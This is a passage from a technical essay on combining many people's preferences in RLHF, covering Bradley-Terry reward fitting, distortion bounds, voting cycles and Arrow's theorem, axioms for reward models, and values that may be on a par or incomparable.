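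They tested this on two artificial sets of choice shares that have the same closest fit under the model, although only one set fits it exactly. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores moved towards the same target for both sets. The average error in the predicted choice shares fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the set that fits the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the other. Most of that 6.6-point error would remain however many comparisons they added.

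Pukdee and colleagues also show that the choices fit the model if, for a given prompt, the chosen and rejected responses are statistically independent. A dataset whose better responses are edited versions of the worse ones strongly violates this condition, so the model may fit it badly.

### How much can users lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss in average utility with a ratio called distortion. This is the best average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that training produces, in the worst case over all possible populations of users. A distortion of 1 means that training always achieves the best possible average utility, and a distortion of 2 means that users might get only half of it.

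They put every user's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that each user follows a personal Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(u_A - u_B)\big)$$

The parameter $\beta$ here measures how reliably people choose the response they prefer, and is different from the penalty weight in the RLHF formula. When $\beta$ is near zero, people choose almost at random. When it is very large, they always pick the better response, even if it is only slightly better. If a user would pick the worst possible response over the best possible response 1% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6.

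With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to win comparisons against any rival policy, achieves exactly this bound. RLHF does worse. With no limit on how far the policy may differ from the starting model, RLHF's distortion is at most $D(\beta)^2$, and for large $\beta$ it is at least about $\beta$, twice the best possible.

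The grant example fits this framework if one unit is rescaled to 0.1. Low-income students then gain 1 from the information, and the others lose 0.1. Average utility is 0.20 with the information and 0.08 without it, a ratio of 2.5.

| $\beta$ | Users who choose the grant information | Best possible distortion, $D(\beta)$ | Upper limit for RLHF without a drift limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
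| 4.6 | 51% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 42% | 5.00 | 25.0 |
| Users never err | 20% | no limit | no limit |

Unreliable choices help the low-income minority here. High-income users hardly care about the grant information, so when $\beta$ is low they choose almost at random, while low-income students still choose it most of the time. As $\beta$ rises, high-income users' slight preference against the information leads them to vote against it reliably. At $\beta = 4.6$, a majority can't reject a response that is more than 2.34 times as good as the alternative, and the grant information is only slightly above that threshold.

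Some loss is unavoidable because the logistic curve flattens out. Suppose $\beta$ is 4.6 and 2.3% of users value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The other users value it at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The minority's preference is 100 times as strong, but it moves their choices only about 43 times as far from an even split (49 percentage points, compared with 1.15). The two groups' votes therefore cancel out, leaving every comparison at 50%. The special response has 100/43, or about 2.3, times the average utility of the others, but nothing in the data distinguishes it. With many responses, a method that guesses will almost always miss it.

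If each user makes several comparisons, a method could look for the minority in the pattern of each person's answers. Gölz and colleagues show that the lower bound still applies to RLHF and Nash learning because neither does this.

RLHF does much worse when the policy must stay close to the starting model, because its distortion can then grow exponentially with $\beta$. In the example that proves this, raters almost always compare responses A and B with a third response, C, which usually beats both. Most users get some value from A and none from B, but a tiny minority loves B, which gives B a slightly better record against C. The fitted score is therefore higher for B than for A, although A has far more average utility. Training then moves the policy towards B rather than C, because the starting model almost never writes C and the drift limit keeps C rare. Filling the pool with copies of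 C would have the same effect as comparing C more often.

This example depends on a mismatch between the responses that raters compare and those that the starting model tends to write. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match, so the exponential result may not apply to a developer who collects comparisons of the starting model's own responses. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit. Gölz and colleagues consider this a concern for Chatbot Arena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

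These bounds all describe worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues call 2.34 quite a reasonable guarantee. The ratios also depend on where zero lies on the utility scale. If every response in the grant example gave every user 0.5 more utility (ignoring the upper limit of 1), the averages would be 0.70 and 0.58, and the ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.2, though no one's choices would change.

### Guarantees for groups

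A good average for a population is compatible with bad results for some members. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) extends the bound to groups of users. The method trains a policy that takes a user's group memberships as input, as a chatbot with stored information about its users might. With enough data, the guarantee $D(\beta)$ holds for every group, measured against the best single policy for that group.

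The problem is hard because the groups can overlap. A young, low-income user in a rural area belongs to three groups but receives only one response. Training a separate policy for every combination of ten groups could require 1,024 policies, each trained on a small fraction of the data. The new method instead combines what it learns about each of a user's groups. It needs only one comparison per user, and the amount of data it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, although small groups still require a larger overall sample.

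A group's distortion approaches 1 when almost all its members share a favourite response that the policy can give. Knowing users' incomes would therefore settle the grant example. But Brodkey and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the old bound if the groups are unrelated to people's preferences.

A test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training and separate ratings to measure utility. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. Choosing among four coffees is a much smaller problem than choosing among all possible responses to a prompt. The method also requires the developer to name the groups in advance.

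### Collecting better data

The impossibility results concern anonymous choices between two responses, so one option is to collect a different kind of preference data. Raheja and Pochhi report a proof that pairwise choices cannot identify the different types of rater in a population, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses.

Recording who made each choice also helps, because an even split between A and B could come from two opposed camps or from raters who don't care either way. Shirali and colleagues show that pairs of judgements by the same person are enough to estimate how much preferences vary between people, and they use this estimate to correct direct preference optimisation. The correction is approximate, but it needs no other information about the raters.

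An exact method requires every type of rater to judge every pair and uses only the cases where they all agree. In the earlier example, where two raters choose A 90% and 30% of the time, both choose A in 27% of cases and both choose B in 7%. The logarithm of 27/7 is 1.35, and half of that, 0.68, is the difference between A's and B's scores, averaged over the two raters. With the more extreme pair of raters, both would choose B only about once in 1.25 million comparisons, so a developer could hardly measure the average this way. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of rater, any exact method that trains the policy directly on such choices must discard the disagreements.

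One test simulated three types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Training a reward model on unanimous choices raised its agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. The researchers suggest it may be more practical to train a separate reward model for each type, average the scores and relabel the data with the result.

A more direct remedy is to ask people how strongly they prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters could report their utilities, fitting a score to them by least squares would recover the average exactly. The grant information would then score 1.2. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum try to measure strength of preference with the amounts of money that raters gave, and they train policies on those amounts instead of plain choices.

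In the first test, raters judged two models that differed on only three prompts, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on choices. Training on the amounts was right in 91.7% of the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed.

Their second test used an existing reward model as the source of true utilities, and the policy trained on strengths reached a 50% higher average reward than the one trained on choices. That policy learned from exact differences, however, and human answers are noisier. With real answers, the gains were smaller:

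| Test of the trained policies | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by the amounts raters gave | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, when the difference is one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, when the difference is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

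The policy trained on amounts did better where more was at stake and worse on style, which is the trade-off one would want. But both policies scored close to chance on the higher-stakes measure and lost nearly every comparison with GPT-4, so this is weak evidence that the method would improve a strong model.

The amounts were also hypothetical, and Whitfill and Slocum set out to capture one developer's preferences across prompts, not to combine the preferences of different people. Money is a doubtful common scale for combining them, because a low-income student may be able to offer only a little for information worth a great deal to her. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by the typical spread of those amounts, which removes much of the effect of wealth. The student's amount for the grant would still stand out from her other amounts. But this also gives a rater who cares deeply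 about everything no more influence than one who cares about very little.

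## Do voting paradoxes rule out one score for many people?

A group can have cyclic preferences even if each of its members ranks the responses consistently. The smallest example needs three raters, who here rank the loan responses:

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Every response loses to another by two votes to one, which makes this a Condorcet cycle. The loan user's three moods gave the same three orders, and a separate score for each mood was enough to describe her. A separate score for each rater would work here too, but a developer who wants one score for all three raters cannot make it agree with every majority.

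*Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (2024) points out that the majorities in a cycle can be arbitrarily close to unanimous. Suppose ten responses are arranged in a circle, and each of ten raters ranks a different response first and the rest in order around the circle. For each response, nine of the ten raters prefer it to the next one, so whichever response the developer picks, nine raters prefer the one before it.

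### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is only one way to combine rankings. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that every other way has a fault too, and Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies it to RLHF. The theorem concerns any method that turns the raters' rankings of three or more responses into a ranking for the group. No such method can meet all five of these conditions:

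| Condition | What it requires | Does Bradley-Terry training meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The method works whatever rankings the raters have | Yes |
| Pareto | If every rater prefers A to B, so does the group | Yes, in the ideal case |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's order of A and B depends only on how each rater orders A and B | No |
| Transitivity | The group's ranking contains no cycles | Yes |
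| No dictator | No single rater's preferences always prevail | Yes |

Mishra leaves the first condition implicit and lists the other four. In the ideal case, every response can have its own score and all pairs appear equally often in the data.

*The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) describes Arrow's theorem as a generalisation of the three-rater cycle. The theorem's independence condition requires a method to rank each pair of responses based only on how raters rank that pair. Majority voting meets this condition, but the cycle shows that it can fail to produce a consistent ranking. Arrow's theorem shows that every other method that meets the condition can also fail, unless it copies one rater or ignores unanimous preferences.

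RLHF avoids Arrow's impossibility theorem by giving up independence, the condition that the group's order of two responses depends only on how each rater orders those two. Bradley-Terry scores rank responses by their Borda count, which gives a response one point each time a rater places it above another response. Suppose three of five raters rank A, B, C and the other two rank B, C, A. B gets 7 points and A gets 6. If the two raters move C to the bottom, so that they rank B, A, C, then A gets 8 points and B still has 7. The group now ranks A above B, although no rater has changed their mind about A and B.

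Arrow's condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, concerns how the scores are derived, and the third option does matter at that stage. The Bradley-Terry formula has a different property of the same name, which takes the scores as fixed.

Giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives may not be a loss, because how A and B each do against C carries some information about how strongly people feel, which a vote between A and B leaves out. But without independence, near-copies and unbalanced comparisons can change the ranking.

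The first condition may also be stronger than needed, because raters' preferences may not be so varied. If raters disagree along only one dimension, such as length, and each prefers responses closer to their own ideal, the majority preferences of an odd number of raters never form a cycle. Of any three responses, nobody ranks the one of middle length last, whereas in the three-rater cycle every response is somebody's last choice.

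Mishra concludes that no unique voting rule can train a model while treating all raters equally, and recommends that developers disclose the rule they use. The choice of rule can decide the result. In Mishra's example, 30% of raters rank A, B, C, 45% rank B, C, A, and 25% rank C, A, B. These rankings form a cycle, because majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. B has the most first choices, but if we eliminate C for having the fewest and pass its votes to those raters' second choice, A beats B by 55% to 45%. Arrow's theorem shows that every rule has to give up some desirable property, but not that all rules are equally bad.

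*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) lists further differences between RLHF and an election. An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that every voter ranks them all. In RLHF, the possible responses are practically endless, each rater sees only a few, and the raters may not represent the users. An election also has to produce a winner, while a reward model has to score responses that no rater has seen. The paper therefore restates unanimity to cover unseen responses and a whole population of raters. If everyone would prefer one response to another by more than some margin, the preferred response should score higher by more than that margin. Dai and Fleisig also warn against reading Arrow's theorem as proof that direct public input can't work, because which conditions are worth requiring depends on the decision.

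Mishra also uses a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen, which requires neither independence nor a transitive ranking. In Sen's example, a prude and a libertine have one copy of a scandalous novel. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have the libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides whether he himself reads it, then nobody reading it ranks above the prude reading it, and the libertine reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the libertine reading it, so the ranking forms a cycle. Mishra infers that RLHF cannot respect every user's private preferences. This seems too broad, because the conflict depends on people caring about what others read, and a chatbot can give two users different responses.

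### How likely is a cycle?

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) set a weaker requirement than Arrow's. In every pair, the response most raters prefer must get the higher score. If no pair is tied, such a score exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. This condition is easier to satisfy than the loop test for Bradley-Terry scores because it concerns only the order of the responses, not the choice shares.

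Checking every set of three responses is enough to find out whether there is a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Any longer cycle can be shortened in the same way.

Liu and colleagues then prove that cycles are almost unavoidable when there are many responses. If three or more raters each have a ranking drawn at random, with all rankings equally likely, then for $n$ responses

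$$P(\text{some cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. They conclude that models trained with RLHF will fail to represent human preferences effectively.

The case of three raters shows where the result comes from. Three responses have six possible rankings, so three raters can rank them in 216 ways, of which 12 produce a cycle. Any set of three responses therefore has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle. If we divide 300 responses into 100 separate sets of three, the chance that none forms a cycle is $(17/18)^{100}$, or about 0.3%.

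The same arithmetic shows that the existence of a cycle implies little about the rest of the comparisons. Fifty responses contain 19,600 sets of three. With three raters, about 1,090 of these sets (6%) form cycles on average, and the share rises only to about 8.8% with very many raters. Even when the three raters' rankings are unrelated, a score can match most of the majority preferences. When there are many responses, scoring each one by its average position in the three rankings agrees with the majority on about 84% of pairs.

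A second theorem drops the assumption that all rankings are equally likely. It uses the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight, with larger weights for better responses. A rater picks a first choice with probabilities proportional to the weights, then picks a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. The probability of a cycle still approaches 1 exponentially fast, as long as the weights stay within fixed bounds.

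The theorem's cycles can appear even when one score per response describes the whole population perfectly. In the Luce model, a rater places A above B with probability $w_A/(w_A + w_B)$. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with scores $\log w_A$ and $\log w_B$, so the scores also give the choice shares. With equally likely rankings, the population splits evenly on every pair, so equal scores describe it perfectly. Cycles appear because the theorem fixes the number of raters while the number of responses grows, and the majorities in a small panel often differ from those in the population.

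Three raters drawn from a Luce population with the loan responses' original scores of 1.0, 0.3 and −0.5 produce a cycle about 2.2% of the time. With 101 raters, the chance is below one in a thousand. The theorem is a good reason not to trust the majorities of three raters on a long list of responses, but it isn't evidence that the population has cyclic preferences.

Liu and colleagues also divided a population at random among the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle. These cycles are in the population itself, but nothing suggests that real populations divide at random.

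A cycle doesn't always affect which response is best, either. In another of their examples, one response beats each of three others with 51–53% of the vote, while the other three form a cycle. A score can still rank the winner first, which is all that best-of-N sampling requires. A developer has to choose a response that loses to another, or randomise among several as some methods do, only when no response beats all the others.

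### Cycles in real votes

Real elections usually have a Condorcet winner. *BallotRank* (2026) reports one in 98.7% of Scottish council elections (1,056 of 1,070), but in only 73.6% of 22,309 polls on a free ranked-voting website. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), whose data include Tour de France results and rankings of cities, found a strict Condorcet winner in 86% of cases. In another 8%, some candidate tied with at least one rival but lost to none.

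These figures can overstate how common cycles are, because ties can leave a poll without a winner even when there is no cycle. They can also understate it, because they miss cycles among the lower candidates. Still, they show that voters in ordinary local elections almost always agree enough to produce a winner, while people who answer miscellaneous online polls often do not. *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (2020) notes that researchers widely acknowledge that real preferences can be far from the assumption that all rankings are equally likely.

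We lack comparable figures for chatbot responses, because measuring a majority cycle requires many raters for each of its three pairs of responses. The closest data are the Chatbot Arena votes that Xing analysed, but those votes compare whole models across many prompts.

Some numbers that look like rates of voting cycles don't measure how often human preferences form them. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats six measurements of language models, such as accuracy and running time, as if they were voters. In 51 of 57 exam subjects, at least one panel of three measurements produced a cycle among three models. A cycle had many chances to appear, because each subject had 20 possible panels and many sets of three models. Measurements of speed and accuracy also have less in common than most people do. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests its method on cycles of responses, but it builds them by changing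 the criterion from one pair to the next, for instance from honesty to helpfulness. These cycles show that such a pattern is possible, but not how often raters produce it.

Developers may also remove cycles before anybody can count them. The data pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) looks for groups of similar comparisons whose labels form cycles. If a label in a cycle contradicts a trusted reward model, the pipeline corrects it or gives it less weight. This makes sense when cycles come from careless labels, but if they come from real disagreement between raters, it settles the disagreement in favour of that model.

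### When a score overrules everyone

When majority preferences form a cycle, no score can agree with all of them, but two weaker requirements seem reasonable. Pareto optimality, Arrow's second condition applied to scores, requires that if every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if majority preferences put the responses in an order without cycles, the scores follow that order.

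In the ideal case, Bradley-Terry training satisfies the first demand. If everyone prefers A to B, then anyone who prefers B to some third response also prefers A to it, so A has the higher average win rate. Bradley-Terry training fails the second demand, as the earlier examples with a clear majority order showed.

Real reward models, however, compute scores from features of the text. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that such scores can fail to meet even the first demand. In the paper's model, the score is a weighted sum of the features, and each rater ranks responses the same way but with their own weights. The next table adapts the paper's example and shows how detailed and how warm each response is relative to R. The training data contain every comparison among P, Q and R.

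| Response | Detail | Warmth | Value to 60% of raters | Value to 40% of raters | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.27 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S (new) | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.27 |

The larger group likes detail and warmth equally, while the smaller group dislikes detail and doesn't care about warmth. Each pair among P, Q and R splits raters 60–40, so the best-fitting scores are evenly spaced. P and Q are equally warm, and the spacing can be even only if warmth has no weight in the score. S is less detailed than R but much warmer. The reward model therefore scores S below R, although every rater prefers S.

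S is not in the training data here. Ge and colleagues produce the same failure among responses that raters did compare by adding a near-copy of each response, which barely changes the fitted weights. Their theorem shows that the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad class of other convex losses can all violate both demands.

They first tried to repair the method by using only the winner of each majority vote. This guarantees the majority order whenever some set of weights can produce it. But they prove that any such rule whose scores are weighted sums must sometimes overrule a unanimous preference.

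Their final proposal starts from the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in majority votes. It considers only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Within those limits, it puts the response with the most wins first, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. The result satisfies both demands. But it requires searching over rankings rather than minimising a loss, so it doesn't fit easily into how developers train reward models.

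### One label per pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, offer an explanation for why RLHF works as well as it does even though standard training violates such basic demands. In practice, usually only one rater labels each pair, so the data record every comparison as a complete win for one side. They prove that when each response can have its own score, training on such data follows the majority order and puts the Condorcet winner first, if the data contain one.

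The fit still ranks responses by their average win rate. With one label per pair, that rate depends only on how many others a response beat, and the Copeland rule ranks by the same number. A response that beat all the others therefore comes first.

The weakness of this defence is that one rater's choice may differ from the majority's. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C, and a different rater labels each pair. All three labels match the majorities only 22% of the time, and 24% of the time they form a cycle that the population's majorities don't have. A reward model that follows the labels can therefore misrepresent what most people prefer.

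The guarantee is even weaker for the usual datasets. When each response appears in a single comparison, following the recorded majorities only means scoring every winner above the response it beat. How the reward model generalises to other pairs matters more. It gives similar scores to similar texts, so a thousand raters who each judge a slightly different pair of a warm and a blunt response have much the same effect as a thousand raters judging one pair. Their labels then average out to choice shares, and the ranking again resembles the Borda count.

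Xiao and colleagues suggest a small change for developers who collect several labels per pair, which is to replace those labels with the majority's choice before training. The fit then follows the Copeland rule, based on the majorities among those raters. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, many prominent developers already do this because they regard the minority's labels as noise. In the earlier example with groups of 60%, 30% and 10%, the change would put A first instead of B, which also has the higher average utility.

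Finding the majority preference takes more raters than one might expect. When 60% of people prefer A, a panel of three picks A by majority vote 65% of the time, and a panel of 25 does so about 85% of the time.

Majority labels also discard the margins, so a 51–49 vote counts as much as a 99–1 vote. Scores trained on these labels can no longer predict what share of people would choose one response over another. If the labels contain no cycle, the loss keeps falling as the scores move further apart, and their spacing then depends on when training stops or on any penalty the developer puts on large scores. In RLHF, the spacing determines how often the policy writes each response, so a developer who uses majority labels to get the right order loses control over those frequencies.

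Xiao and colleagues think the classical demands are not enough for a language model, because it produces a distribution of responses rather than a single winner. They propose further criteria, and RLHF fails the one that requires fair treatment of subgroups with different preferences.

### Better-balanced comparisons

Another possible remedy is to keep the same loss and change either the reward model or the data. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) examine both in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. They treat written principles as the voters, as in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model judge responses against a list of principles. This makes unanimity a more practical concern, because hundreds of raters seldom all agree, but one response can easily be more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another. It would be odd for a reward model to give that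 response the lower score.

A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily respect unanimous preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail if the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree in the features, or the output of a small neural network with one hidden layer and bounded weights. In each case they construct a set of responses that uses up the model's flexibility, leaving none for the pair on which the voters agree. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks, including the transformers that developers use. These are worst cases, and they don't show how often a trained reward model contradicts a unanimous preference.

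Changing the data works better, at least in theory. Each comparison has a direction, such as "warmer and slightly shorter", and a length, which is how far apart the two responses are. In the table above, every comparison between P, Q and R ran towards more detail, and none traded detail against warmth. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, a weighted-sum score never violates unanimity, as long as the voters don't all have the same weights. Covering all directions evenly is not enough if the lengths vary with direction.

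For the Bradley-Terry loss, a short calculation shows why this works. Write the loss on a comparison with score difference $d$ as

$$\log(1+e^{-d}) = \log\big(2\cosh(d/2)\big) - d/2$$

The first part is the same for $d$ and $-d$. With evenly spread comparisons, its average depends only on the size of the score's weights, whichever response each voter prefers. The second part is smallest when the score's weights point in the same direction as the average of the voters' weights, with each voter's weights first scaled to the same length. If every voter values S above R, the average weights also place S above R.

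Fitting one score to the table's two groups would give weights in the ratio of about 0.02 for detail to 0.42 for warmth, and S would score well above R. The same fit still violates majority order. If a change adds one unit of detail and removes half a unit of warmth, the 60% group likes it and the 40% group doesn't, yet the fitted score falls. It falls because the score is an average, and the smaller group dislikes the extra detail more than the larger group likes the change as a whole.

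Hollender and Kraiczy prove that pairwise majority consistency can fail for a large class of losses even with perfectly balanced data, but they doubt that this consistency is desirable in this setting. If two groups have opposite tastes and one grows from 49% to 51%, the score would have to switch abruptly from one group's weights to the other's. In many applications a gradual shift seems more sensible. Dong and colleagues cite this work as showing that a reweighted loss can enforce both unanimity and majority order, but Hollender and Kraiczy prove this only for unanimity, and only with balanced data. A developer might approach that balance by reweighting the comparisons. Rescaling them to equal length is simple, but if some directions are missing from the data, no weighting can supply them and the developer has to collect more comparisons.

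### Finer distinctions expose more cycles

The features that a reward model uses also determine which cycles it can detect. Dong and colleagues split the training loss that remains, beyond the unavoidable uncertainty in people's choices, into two parts:

$$\text{excess loss} = E\big[D(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p)\big] + E\big[D(\tilde p \,\|\, \sigma(r_A - r_B))\big]$$

Here $\bar p$ is the share of raters who choose A over B, and $\tilde p$ is the average share over all pairs that the reward model does not distinguish from A and B. $D$ measures the information lost by using $\tilde p$ in place of $\bar p$. The first part is the loss from merging responses that raters would tell apart. The second is the loss from forcing the merged preferences onto one scale, including any loss due to cycles.

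Their example has three responses in a cycle, with two-thirds majorities. A has one feature, B has another and C has both. A reward model given only the first feature cannot distinguish A from C. When it averages over them, B appears to win exactly half its comparisons, and the cycle disappears. A reward model given both features can distinguish all three responses, but its loss is lowest when it gives them equal scores. Both reward models therefore predict 50% for every pair and lose about 0.057 per comparison. This loss comes entirely from merging A and C in the first model and entirely from the cycle in the second.

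The loss from a cycle also depends heavily on the size of its majorities. If they were 55% instead of two thirds, the loss would be about 0.005 per comparison, less than a tenth as much. A single score could therefore fit a dataset well even if the dataset contained many cycles with narrow majorities.

Dong and colleagues tracked the two parts of the loss separately in the experiments where an intermediate level of detail often gave the lowest total loss. As the reward model used more features, the loss from merging fell and the loss from forcing preferences onto one scale rose. They found the same pattern with artificial raters, whose tastes combined a shared ranking, a cyclic part that varied between types of rater, and random noise.

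Cycles alone cannot explain why the total rises again. A reward model given more detail can still produce the same scores as before, so its lowest achievable loss cannot rise. The increase more likely comes from the fitting. For example, training may have stopped too early, or the more detailed features may not have preserved all the earlier distinctions.

Training the policy can change how much the cycles matter. As the policy shifts towards high-scoring responses, developers may collect new comparisons of the responses it now writes. Dong and colleagues show that cycles become more common in the new data if the responses that form them tend to score highly together, and less common if they tend to score poorly. The training itself doesn't favour either outcome. In their simplified version, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model, the process settles only when all the responses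 the policy still writes have the same score.

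## Is a score for each quality better than one score overall?

A rater who compares responses A and C to the loan question has to weigh A's tact against C's thoroughness, but the data record only the overall judgment. Developers can instead ask about each quality separately and give every response several scores. The practical reason to do this is that several scores show where a response falls short. The philosophical reason is that two things may be good in such different ways that neither is better, yet they aren't equally good.

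### When neither response is better

The best-known argument for this is the small-improvement argument, as Chang (2002) calls it in *The Possibility of Parity*. Suppose the loan user thinks that A, with its message ready to send, is neither better nor worse than C, with its full page of advice. We then polish the message in A slightly, and she prefers the new version, A+, to A. If A and C were equally good, A+ would have to be better than C. But she may still feel that neither A+ nor C is better, in which case A and C were not equally good.

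A single score can't express this. If A and C both score 5 and A+ scores 5.1, then A+ also outscores C. Her preferences violate completeness, which any single score requires. Abel and colleagues conclude that the same limit applies to rewards in general, so a developer whose goal treats, say, happiness and justice as incomparable can't write that goal down as a reward.

The argument predates its name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* cites a hint of it in Leonard Savage's 1954 work and a full version from 1958. It also gives Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, in which a slight improvement to the legal career need not make it the better choice.

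Chang uses a choice between coffee and jasmine tea to answer the objection that the person simply doesn't know which option is better. You might find that neither drink tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea but still not better than the coffee. You are the authority on how the drinks taste to you, and there seems to be no hidden fact about them that you're missing. The same reply applies to a rater's liking for a warm or a thorough answer. It is much weaker for two answers about chest pain, because a rater who can't decide may be missing a medical fact that would show which is better.

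Another objection, which John Broome defends, is that "better" is vague, like "bald", so it is neither true nor false that A is better than C. Chang rejects that too, but she doesn't conclude that such things are incomparable. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one. Mozart is clearly more creative than the hopeless sculptor, so they are comparable. If one tiny step can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart must also be comparable with Michelangelo, though neither is more creative and they aren't equally creative. Chang calls this fourth relation being "on a par". Her critics suspect that her argument has the same flaw as the argument that a man with no hair isn't bald, because removing a single hair never makes someone bald.

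Most of this dispute makes no difference to scoring responses. A single number can't represent two responses as on a par or as incomparable. If "better" is vague, each way of making it precise might have its own score, so there would again be several. Only the ignorance view leaves one true score for the reward model to learn.

In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Chang argues that one thing can be better than another only in some respect. A rater whose instructions ask only for "the better response" has to choose that respect herself. Chang also argues that things can be ranked without a common unit. For example, giving your bonus to Oxfam may be morally better than buying a car, although no unit measures the value of both. Responses could therefore be ranked even if there is no fact about how much better one is than another.

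### Utilities that must all agree

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern already doubted that people can always decide between two options. They mentioned a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility" for people who can't, and left it undeveloped. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, supplied the theory. They represent a person by a set $U$ of utility functions, and the person finds lottery $p$ at least as good as lottery $q$ exactly when every function in the set agrees:

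$$p \succsim q \iff E_p[u] \ge E_q[u] \ \text{ for every } u \in U$$

Such a set exists whenever the preferences are transitive and satisfy independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity. Completeness is the only axiom that drops out. Two utilities are enough for the loan user:

| Response | Utility if tact matters most | Utility if thoroughness matters most |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 |
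| A+ | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| C | 3 | 6 |
| C+ (C, slightly improved) | 3.5 | 6.5 |

Both utilities rank A+ above A, but they rank A and C differently, and even A+ and C differently. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument.

The same set of utilities can also rank lotteries whose outcomes it can't rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a puzzle about this from Caspar Hare. Suppose one policy gives the user A+ if a coin lands heads and C+ if it lands tails, while another gives her C on heads and A on tails. The first policy's response is no better on heads, where she gets A+ instead of C, or on tails, where she gets C+ instead of A. Yet the first policy seems clearly preferable, because it improves both of the responses she might get, from A to A+ and from C to C+. Each utility gives the same ranking as Hare, averaging 5 for the first policy and 4.5 for the second. Language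 models sample their responses, so comparing two policies always means comparing lotteries, and many policies can be ranked even if their individual responses can't.

How many pairs remain unranked depends on how much the utilities differ. Suppose the user's utilities are all weighted averages of the two columns, and she is sure only that tact deserves between 40% and 60% of the weight. As the weight on tact rises from 40% to 60%, A's score rises from 4.2 to 4.8 and C's falls from 4.8 to 4.2, so the pair stays unranked. If A's tact rose from 6 to 8, A would win under every weight in that range. A developer who knows roughly how much each quality matters can therefore rank many pairs without choosing exact weights.

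### What happens to "about the same"

Preference datasets rarely have an option for "neither response is better, and they aren't equal". Some interfaces force a choice. A rater can always pick one response without preferring it, but the dataset then records the pick as a preference.

Other interfaces offer a tie or an "about the same" button. Developers can drop the tied pairs, which discards the judgement. They can also count a tie as half a win for each response, which makes the loss on that pair smallest when the two scores are equal, or fit an extended Bradley-Terry model in which a tie is a third outcome that becomes more likely as the scores get closer. Both of these methods treat a tie as evidence that the responses are nearly equal in value.

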